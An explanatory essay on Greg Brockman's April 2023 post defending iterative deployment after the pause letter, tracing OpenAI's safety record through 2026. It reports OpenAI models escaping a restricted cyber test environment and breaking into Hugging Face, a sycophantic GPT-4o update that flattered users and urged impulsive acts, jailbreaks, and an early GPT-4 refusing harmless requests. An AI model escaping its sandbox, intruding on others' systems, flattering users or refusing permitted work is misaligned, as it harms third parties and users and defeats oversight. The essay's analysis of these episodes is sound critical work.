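# Greg Brockman's April 2023 post on AI safety after the pause letter

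## The pause letter and what Brockman wrote

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and which he co-founded in December 2015. On 12 April 2023 he published a long message on Twitter about how the company approaches safety. A month earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, which Brockman presented in a live video. Thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, had since signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. Brockman instead proposed to keep building, test heavily, release in small steps, and tell governments about the biggest projects. He is still OpenAI's president, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, shows him as the public face of a new OpenAI model.

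The argument depends on a few technical terms. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. Developers set the parameters in a training run, a single long computation that adjusts them on data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), training compute for the leading systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, though some people use the term more broadly. A speaker at a Brookings (2023) event, for example, included stronger systems that developers had not yet finished.

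Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's account of this work, reposted as *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*, covers both what users explicitly ask for and what they take for granted, such as truthfulness and safety. The company's main method at the time was to train models on human feedback about their answers. Deployment comes after training, when a company releases the model to users through a product like ChatGPT or an interface for programmers. The distinction matters because the people who signed the letter wanted to stop training, and OpenAI mostly replied about deployment.

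### The letter

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. It is dated 22 March 2023, although Tech Monitor reported in early April that its best-known supporters had signed it the previous week. Its central request was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

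The letter gave two reasons for a pause. The first was that the industry was in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The second was that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to automate away all jobs or to build minds that might one day outnumber and replace people.

During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the signatories wanted more of it to go into making existing systems accurate, interpretable and robust. Their requests to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, liability for harm,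 and public money for safety research.

By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Elon Musk, who had helped Brockman and others found OpenAI. The institute's list of prominent names includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI.

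The letter also quoted OpenAI. In a recent statement on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), the company had written that at some point it might be important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems". It had added that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit how fast their training compute grew. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." This was clever because OpenAI had already granted that outside review before training could become necessary. The disagreement was therefore about timing, and the company could settle it only by explaining what would have to happen first.

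### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's first reply was a statement on 5 April, and the letter was only one source of pressure on the company that week. Italy had banned ChatGPT over data protection, Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating it, and President Biden had just told reporters that AI companies must put safety first. The newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week, in *OpenAI Plays Hot Potato in Safety Blog Post*, interpreted the statement as a hurried answer to the regulators and to looming lawsuits. That seems right for much of the statement, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which has whole sections on children, privacy and factual accuracy and does not mention the letter.

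Several of OpenAI's points bear on a pause. The company had spent more than six months after GPT-4 finished training making it safer before release. It wanted regulation to ensure that powerful systems undergo rigorous safety evaluations. It also argued that laboratory testing is limited because nobody can foresee every way people will use or abuse a system, so developers learn to make a system safe partly by releasing it gradually to more users. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The company wrote that safety and capability "should go hand in hand", because its best safety work had come from its most capable models, which follow instructions better and are easier to steer. On that view, halting work on more capable models would also delay safety research.

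The company's closest thing to a concession was its remark that it "may sometimes be necessary to take longer" than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. But it meant a delay between training and release, when the developer already has the model and decides how long to wait. The signatories wanted the delay to come before training, and they wanted outsiders to control it.

The statement did not mention existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity. In *AI #6: Agents of Change* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, summed up the company's approach to safety as "Short term only." According to What Did OpenAI Do This Week, AI experts and political figures were asking whether OpenAI acknowledged such a risk. Brockman's post came a week after the statement and went further on existential risk than his company had.

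The next day, 13 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he was asked about the letter. Altman said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. The company was not, and would not be "for some time", The Decoder (2023) reported. He also complained that the signatories had "totally left out" the safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder guessed that he meant plugins, which connected GPT-4 to the internet and to other software. If so, he had a point, because a ban on training stronger models does not restrict what a company attaches to a model it already has.

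In *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things* (2023), Mowshowitz welcomed the news as "something not entirely unlike a pause", which OpenAI had chosen for its own reasons. One of his readers found the gap unsurprising, pointing out that three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. Another worried more about OpenAI training GPT-5 later, with lessons learned from mass use, than about it training GPT-5 already. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI and a signatory of the pause letter, had said that nobody would launch a training run bigger than GPT-4's for six to nine months in any case, because the new chips took time to install.

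Altman's later remarks support the same conclusion. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, which would last until mid-November, some weeks after the requested pause would have ended. In June he said the company was "nowhere close to it". So OpenAI may well have done roughly what the signatories wanted with its next big model, without ever agreeing to. But outsiders had only Altman's word for this, and in February Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales data that GPT-5 was already in training. This helps show why the signatories had insisted on a verifiable pause.

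### The post, in order

Brockman's message was a single long tweet, though people often call it a thread. He began by saying that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before deployment and had built it on years of alignment research done "in anticipation of models like GPT-4". He said the company's goal was for each model it released to be its most aligned so far. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman on AI Safety, Critics Remain Skeptical*, he said that GPT-3 had been released with no special alignment, GPT-3.5 was "aligned enough" for use in ChatGPT, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's safety metrics.

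This is a comparative standard, under which each model has to beat the one before it on measures the company chooses. The signatories had proposed an absolute standard, safety beyond a reasonable doubt, as judged by outsiders. A model could pass Brockman's test and fail theirs, so the record he offered does not meet their demand, even if it is accurate.

He also wrote that developers should report "powerful training runs" to governments, and that rules should require "dangerous capability testing" to check whether a model could cause severe harm or give serious help to someone causing it. He supported safety standards, regulation and some governance of large-scale computing, with details that would "adapt over time" as the technology changed. The signatories had also wanted governments to track powerful systems and large pools of computing power, so the two sides shared more common ground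 than the tone of the dispute suggests. But a reporting requirement, unlike a pause, lets a run go ahead, and Analytics India Magazine mentions no size at which a run would count as powerful.

The AI Explained video *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* (2023), published on YouTube the day after the post, quoted Brockman on the importance of addressing the whole spectrum of risks, from present-day issues to "longer term existential ones". The presenter thought it telling that Brockman had not dismissed the existential risks as fearmongering. This was a change from the statement of 5 April. It also made his position harder to defend, because he could no longer reject a pause on the grounds that talk of extinction is nonsense.

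Instead, he made an argument about prediction. He wrote that perhaps the most common theme in the long history of AI was "incorrect confident predictions from experts". He named no one, but the remark brings to mind the many experts who had just signed a warning. It applies equally to experts who are confident that their next model will be safe, and Brockman's remedy seems to allow for that. He argued that the technology should have "early and frequent contact with reality" while developers build, test, deploy and improve it, to avoid errors that nobody notices.

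He had a specific proposal for doing so, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted at length on his blog. During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment. OpenAI could release successive checkpoints from the same run, producing "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of the "infrequent major model upgrades" it had released until then. Brockman presented this as a safety opportunity that people seldom discuss. However, the proposal would spread out the release of a stronger model without delaying its creation. Checkpoints that improve on GPT-4 have to come from a training run that goes beyond GPT-4, which is the one activity the signatories wanted to halt.

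Toward the end of the post, Brockman wrote that the change AI would bring was cause for both "optimism and concern", and that people inside OpenAI shared the whole range of emotions. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, was among those concerned. In a remark that Willison posted on 13 April, Leike asked whether everyone could "pause and think" before wiring language models into the whole economy, since the technology was immature and "we don't understand how it works". His worry was about deployment, which Brockman wanted early and often. Brockman's last line was about the chance "to design the future together". The presenter at AI Explained liked the sentiment but noted that, for now, a few people at the top of a few companies were making the decisions for billions of others.

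### What he left open

Neither Analytics India Magazine nor AI Explained reports that the post mentions the letter, and the passage Willison copied does not mention it. Brockman seems to have responded to the letter's theme and left Altman to address the letter itself. Analytics India Magazine found the post generic, with nothing new in it. That is a little harsh, because the post discusses reporting training runs and an idea about checkpoints, neither of which was in the company's statement a week earlier.

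The harsher verdict fits better on the question of when to stop training. OpenAI had written that independent review before training and limits on the growth of compute might be needed at some point. The signatories replied that this point had come. A direct answer would have named the condition that had not yet been met, such as a certain score on a dangerous capability test or a model beyond some size. The statement of 5 April contains no such condition, and nobody who summarised Brockman's post found one there. He wanted governments to require the tests, but he did not say whether OpenAI should finish a training run if the model failed one halfway through.

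## The claim that safety improves along with capability

Brockman based his case for continuing on OpenAI's record, from GPT-3, which had no special alignment, to GPT-4, which had six months of testing. Each model was more capable than the last and, by his account, safer.

That record fits two explanations. OpenAI may have put more work into alignment with every release and become better at it, or greater capability may itself help with alignment, as the company had argued on 5 April. The difference matters for a pause because, if the gains came mostly from effort, OpenAI could have kept making them with GPT-4 without training its successor.

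### What OpenAI measured

The presenter of *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* believed that Brockman's remark about safety metrics referred to a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The chart shows how often each model behaved incorrectly on two kinds of prompt. Disallowed prompts ask for things OpenAI forbids, such as instructions for making a bomb, and the model should refuse them. Sensitive prompts concern subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, and the model should follow OpenAI's policies on how to respond.

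GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for testing how readily a model produces abusive text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are big improvements, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. However, OpenAI wrote the policies and ran the tests, and its discussion of the results does not give the number of prompts. The chart also starts with GPT-3.5, so it does not show how GPT-3 compared.

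To make GPT-4 safer, OpenAI first trained it on human feedback, but the resulting model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and at other times refused harmless requests. An early version declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 as a grader. The grader received a prompt, an answer and a written rubric, and it sorted the answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable reply. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. More than 50 experts in fields like cybersecurity and biological risk also tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI used their findings to collect more training data.

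The grader is good evidence that capability helps safety, since a weaker model would presumably have graded worse. But other results in the same report favour effort as the explanation. When someone asked an early GPT-4 how to make a bomb, it gave an overview of the steps, while a later version refused. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out a true statement from appealing false ones, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before human feedback training and much better afterwards. The alignment training also made GPT-4 worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

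A more capable model seems to have given OpenAI better tools, but most of the improvement in safety came from using them. Capability alone made GPT-4 only slightly more truthful, and the early version still explained how to make bombs.

### Why a lower rate does not settle the risk

All these figures are rates per prompt. The total harm from misuse depends on the number of harmful requests, the share that the model answers, and the average harm per answer. OpenAI's tests measured the share that the model answers.

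Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old model receives one million harmful requests a month and answers 10% of them, giving 100,000 harmful answers. Its successor's response rate is 82% lower, at 1.8%, but it is more popular and receives ten million harmful requests a month, so it gives 180,000 harmful answers. If each of those is also twice as useful to someone with bad intentions, total harm is 3.6 times what it was. An 82% cut no longer reduces total harm once the number of requests multiplied by the harm per answer has grown about 5.6-fold.

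Use has grown, and in 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT had a billion users. The harm per answer is harder to measure, but OpenAI acknowledged in its report that GPT-4's additional capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces". The presenter of *GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* cited a paper from that same week which found that GPT-4, unlike the original ChatGPT, could use tools and devise novel chemical compounds. That ability might lead to cancer drugs or chemical weapons. He wondered whether a smarter model "can ever really be safer", however much feedback its developers give it.

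Whether models become safer as they become more capable depends on what "safer" means. A model's tendency to do harm can fall while its ability to do harm grows, and Brockman's metrics cover only the tendency. In OpenAI's favor, even 180,000 answers giving an overview of bomb-making may do little damage if they add nothing to what a web search would turn up. The potential damage grows as models begin to offer help that people cannot easily find elsewhere.

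### The reception

The post received little coverage. Analytics India Magazine thought it vague and complained that OpenAI kept avoiding the "how" of safety. The criticism is fair to the post, but less so to OpenAI, which had described the grader and the expert testing in some detail in a report a month earlier. But OpenAI had left GPT-4's size, training compute and data out of that report, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not check much of the "how".

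The magazine also quoted two critics who had replied to Brockman. Serge Toarca, the chief executive of the software company ParseHub, objected that OpenAI tests its models only on their output. A tester who sees a hundred refusals still does not know why the model refused, or whether it would refuse a request in a form nobody tried. Toarca pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. Theo, a futurist and author, argued that OpenAI's existing guardrails could not protect people.

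OpenAI had already acknowledged the problem of jailbreaks, writing that its measures made bad behaviour harder to elicit, "but doing so is still possible", and that developers should therefore also monitor for abuse after release. An average over a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to what a determined person can elicit. In the invented example, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1.8% chance of success, has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but people who find a jailbreak can share it, so the next person needs only one attempt.

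The AI Explained presenter was friendlier. To support Brockman's mention of existential risk, he cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. He added that many researchers might not have replied, so nobody knew how representative the result was. *The Future of GPT* (2023), a post on a programmer's personal blog, covers many of the same topics as the video, but also asks whether exaggerating the dangers might stifle breakthroughs.

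### Leike's resignation

A more serious challenge came a year later from inside OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the alignment work on GPT-4, later ran the company's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team was meant to solve alignment before anyone built a highly dangerous and uncontrollable system, and OpenAI had publicly pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 both men left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities.

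His most concrete complaint, quoted by Lawfare, was that the team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. In *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode recorded shortly afterwards, Zvi Mowshowitz cited a TechCrunch report that the team had asked for only a fraction of the promised 20% and had repeatedly not received it. He added that the pledge was modest to begin with, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had at the time. He expected the company to have ten times as much within two years, which would have reduced the team's share to about 2%.

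If safety gains come mostly from effort, they last only as long as the company keeps up the effort. Mowshowitz also mentioned reports, which he had not tested himself, that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4o, was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. If the reports were right, OpenAI had released a more capable model that was worse on one of the measures on which GPT-4 had improved.

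Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously goes beyond the evidence. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial", though a polite farewell is weak evidence too. As Mowshowitz explained on Cognitive Revolution, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that departing employees would lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage OpenAI.

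In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, a joint reply to Leike, Brockman again offered GPT-4 as an example of careful work, but he and Altman were less comfortable about what came next. They wrote that "the future is going to be harder than the past" and that safety work would have to rise to match the stakes of each new model. Systems that act on a user's behalf would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They did not know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and they were willing to delay releases because of it.

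A bar is a tougher standard than Brockman's April 2023 goal that each model should improve on the last. However, the reply does not specify where the bar is, and the bar applies to release, so OpenAI could still train a model that missed it. The two men also did not respond to the complaint about computing power, which was the easiest to check. Altman did agree with Leike, in a separate message, that "we have a lot more to do".

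### Astra and Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Brockman repeated the comparison he had made in 2023, telling Stratechery that OpenAI's new model, Astra, was "our most aligned model yet". He gave no figures in the interview. Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and he said that much of the computing power went into safety and alignment. He described safety, security, alignment and capability as requirements with their own standards, and said OpenAI wanted to "progress them together".

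He then said that the requirements other than capability were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". This is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic view of 2023, because safety would not hold up development if it improved along with capability. His remark suggests that OpenAI can now make models more capable faster than it can make them safe, which is close to what worried the signatories of the pause letter.

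Another part of the interview raises a similar difficulty. Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year painstakingly writing instructions telling its models how to do things, and that many of these now made Astra perform worse. He compared them to training wheels. The interviewer asked whether giving models fewer and fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable. Brockman replied that OpenAI was raising its standards and could see a way to make models easier to monitor. That is a forecast, though it may turn out to be true. He had also just acknowledged that an OpenAI model had done "very creative things" to escape its test environment in the Hugging Face incident, in which it broke into another company's systems.

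Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, went further in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

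Unlike OpenAI's six months with GPT-4, Anthropic's delay comes before training, as the signatories had wanted, so there is no finished model to steal or misuse in the meantime. But the delay is much shorter than the pause they asked for, and it binds only Anthropic, which decides for itself when to resume. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is the setback to Anthropic, but the delay seems to postpone dangerous AI by far less. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median estimate of only two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start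 in January with better methods than it had in November.

Lifland had more hope for a second measure in the same announcement, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. The wait matters because AI now does a good deal of that work. ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. Lifland estimated that keeping to the 14 days throughout would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

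A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought people were paying too much attention to the six weeks. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, the kind of resources Leike had said he could not get at OpenAI.

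## Frequent releases as a guard against wrong predictions

Anthropic's delay gives it time to prepare for a model that does not exist yet. Brockman's post offered a reason to doubt how much a developer can learn that way: people have a poor record of predicting what AI will do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts have often made confident predictions about AI that turned out to be wrong.
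2. Some of these errors stay hidden until people use a system in the real world.
3. An error does less damage, and is easier to trace, when the latest change to the system was small.
4. So developers should release early, often and in small steps.

The third premise is implicit in Brockman's preference for small steps over major upgrades. Without that premise, early contact with reality would justify large releases just as well. He was fairly modest about the conclusion. In the passage Willison copied, he called such contact only "one way" to avoid unnoticed errors.

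*GPT 5 Will be Released 'Incrementally'* gives examples of wrong predictions about AI. An economist who had seen ChatGPT get a D on his midterm exam predicted that no model would get an A before 2029, but GPT-4 soon got one. In 2021 professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on a set of competition mathematics problems in four years, but a model scored 50% in about one year. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended his past scepticism by noting that few people, even among AI experts, foresaw how neural networks would improve after 2012.

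The experts' record is better than these examples suggest, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares a 2016 survey of AI researchers with what happened later. The researchers expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. Both accounts can be right, because the researchers gave ranges, while Brockman was complaining about confident predictions. For safety, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate a model, because the developer will probably test it too little.

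In 2026, Brockman gave a good example of the second premise. Before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI paid about 200 people to test it. Its staff already had GPT-4, and the older GPT-3.5 looked so bad by comparison that they could hardly imagine anyone wanting it. Brockman told Stratechery that he saw the launch mainly as a way to get the infrastructure ready for GPT-4. Instead, demand broke every system the company had. This mistake was about popularity, not danger, but OpenAI had also been wrong about misuse. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which covers the first two years that outside programmers could build on its models, reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

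Brockman defended the same policy after his TED talk that April. The Hammock Papers, a personal blog, quotes the exchange. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked why there wasn't a huge risk of "something truly terrible emerging". Brockman replied that these were questions of "degree and scale and timing". He said one reason to deploy incrementally was that a technology's integration with the world is itself emergent, meaning roughly that it has effects nobody designed.

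He then raised a problem with his own position. People can easily check a model's answer to a maths problem, but to judge its summary of a book they would have to read all of it, and "No one wants to do that." Releases teach a developer about the errors that users can recognise. As models take on work that is harder to check, both the developer and the users will presumably miss more errors.

### Checkpoints

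During the main stage of a training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answers more likely. Developers save checkpoints along the way, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A later checkpoint has learned from more text, or from the same text more times, which the AI Explained presenter compared to rewatching a film and understanding it better. Better prediction usually brings higher scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the gains tend to shrink as the run goes on, and any particular skill can stop improving or get worse.

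Brockman called it "easy" to create a series of slightly better AIs this way. Saving the checkpoints is easy, but a checkpoint from this stage only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have to fine-tune it by training it further on good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. They have to repeat this for every checkpoint they want to release, because fine-tuning one changes only that checkpoint's parameters. They also have to repeat the safety tests, because a later checkpoint may have abilities that the earlier one lacked.

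Developers can reuse much of the data and many of the tests, so the second round should take less work than the first. Still, OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 between training and release. At that pace, six checkpoints one after another would take three years. If each took a month, it would get a sixth of the time that Brockman cited as evidence of care at the start of the post. A week earlier, OpenAI had promised to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models, which suggests longer tests.

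The presenter illustrated what successive checkpoints might look like with unicorn drawings that Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher, had requested from GPT-4 as OpenAI kept training it. The drawings improved over several months, but they probably show the effects of later fine-tuning rather than successive checkpoints from the main run. Bubeck got access in September 2022, and Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August.

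### Six small steps or one large one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's public model scores 50% on a test of general ability and its next one will score 80%. Suppose also that models can run convincing scams without human help once they score 63%, and that nobody has predicted this.

If OpenAI goes straight to the 80% model, the scams begin, and the company knows only that the ability appeared somewhere in a 30-point range. The model is 17 points past the danger line. OpenAI can go back to the old version, but it is 30 points worse and users will complain.

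With six releases of 5 points each, the scams begin with the third, at 65%. OpenAI now knows that the line lies between 60% and 65%. It has overshot by only 2 points, and if it goes back to the second release, its users lose only 5 points. It can also fix the problem before it releases anything stronger.

This works only if OpenAI leaves enough time between releases. Suppose victims take three months to notice the scams and report them. If OpenAI releases a model every month, the third one comes out in month three and the first reports arrive in month six, together with the 80% model. The public is then as exposed as it would have been after a single jump, and OpenAI may not know which release caused the problem. With four months between releases, the reports arrive before the fourth model, but the last model comes out 20 months after the first. A slower harm, such as growing emotional dependence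 on a chatbot, could take longer to appear than any release schedule a company would accept.

A small increase in the score can also come with a large increase in ability. If models go from hopeless to expert at scams between 60% and 65%, OpenAI would get no warning from the first two releases. It would still learn which release caused the problem. That may be enough for scams, which OpenAI can reduce by withdrawing the model, but it isn't enough if the first failure can't be undone.

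Small steps also do not make the 80% model safer by themselves. If OpenAI never stops to fix anything, the public ends up with the same model whether the steps are small or large.

### The GPT-4o update

The AI Explained presenter expected OpenAI to follow Brockman's proposal with a "GPT-4.2", perhaps by mid-2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made five major updates to it over the following year. Releases therefore became more frequent, but OpenAI made each update by fine-tuning a pretrained model anew, often combining many small changes it had tested separately, rather than by releasing successive checkpoints of one run. The updates mainly concerned personality and helpfulness. Outsiders cannot tell whether newer models are successive checkpoints of one run, because Brockman declined to discuss such details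 when Stratechery asked whether Astra came from a new pretraining run.

The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

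OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company sided with the trial users. It finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

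This supports Brockman's argument, because two days of real use exposed an error that the tests had missed, and OpenAI had a recent version to go back to. But users also helped cause the error, first through their thumbs-up ratings and then through the trial that persuaded OpenAI to overrule its testers. People often like flattery, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. The flattery was also blatant, and a milder version might have lasted for months. OpenAI wrote that it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

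OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it. It later concluded that no launch is small, and it promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before everyone else.

### GPT-2, sudden change and competition

By early March 2025, several weeks before that update, OpenAI had published its fullest defence of the policy, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to imagine artificial general intelligence arriving in a single leap, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Critics were responding to that document, not Brockman's post, but their objections concern the same policy.

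One dispute concerned GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI later called this "outsized caution" and attributed it to its old belief that AI would advance in a leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the decision. He replied that none of the caution had rested on that belief, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, an approach he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI's new account created a burden of proof under which the company would "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

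Brockman's 2019 explanation mostly supports Brundage. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI explainability and reasoning should inform future AI models*, he said that the system's capabilities had surprised OpenAI, which struggled to assess how people would use it. He said that later models would have harmful uses as well as good ones, and that the company needed a "dry run" at not sharing one. That sounds like practice for the future, as OpenAI described it in 2025, but it does not depend on a sudden leap. Surprise led Brockman to hold a model back in 2019 but to favour early release in 2023.

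Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and change little. He doubted that OpenAI could always manage this, since some new systems might differ a lot from the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, objected that gradual rollouts may still expose people to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. His objection holds in the invented example, where the third release causes scams. OpenAI's best reply is that a single large release would have caused more scams, but this assumes better testing would not have caught the problem first.

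In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing models step by step for now but disputed the assumption that progress will stay gradual. He listed several OpenAI releases that had already felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first reasoning model. He most fears jumps at which existing safety methods stop working. Greater ability could both cause that failure and make it more dangerous, so the failure and the danger might well arrive together. He wrote that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

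OpenAI had anticipated some of this, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. These are sensible options, but OpenAI would have to recognize the increased risk before release, and experience with weaker public models may not help it do so.

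Mowshowitz also argued that releases matter beyond what developers learn from them. He called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that massively increased use of language models and spending on them. It was a small technical step, since OpenAI already had GPT-4 and presented the launch as a low-key research preview. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of a released one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable 5.

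Altman had acknowledged the problem before Brockman's post. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes a passage that lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could lead OpenAI to change its deployment plans significantly. Brockman's case for wide access is partly about power. He told Stratechery that it was very important not to confine advanced capabilities to a few laboratories. That may be a good reason to release models, but it does not address the worry that releases leave everyone less time to find mistakes.

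### Hugging Face

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It presented the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode does show that use reveals things tests miss, but OpenAI learned this from a small group under supervision and did not need a public release to do so.

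The next day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills in a restricted environment. The models got out onto the internet and targeted Hugging Face to help them complete the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently launched, and a more capable unreleased model.

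Gradual release offers little protection against an accident like this, because the stronger model did its damage before any release OpenAI could learn from. Earlier releases had not prepared OpenAI well enough either. In August, Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". This is a clear example of his own first premise, with OpenAI as the mistaken expert. According to Forlini, he had already suggested to reporters that models were now good at so many things that it was hard to keep track of each one.

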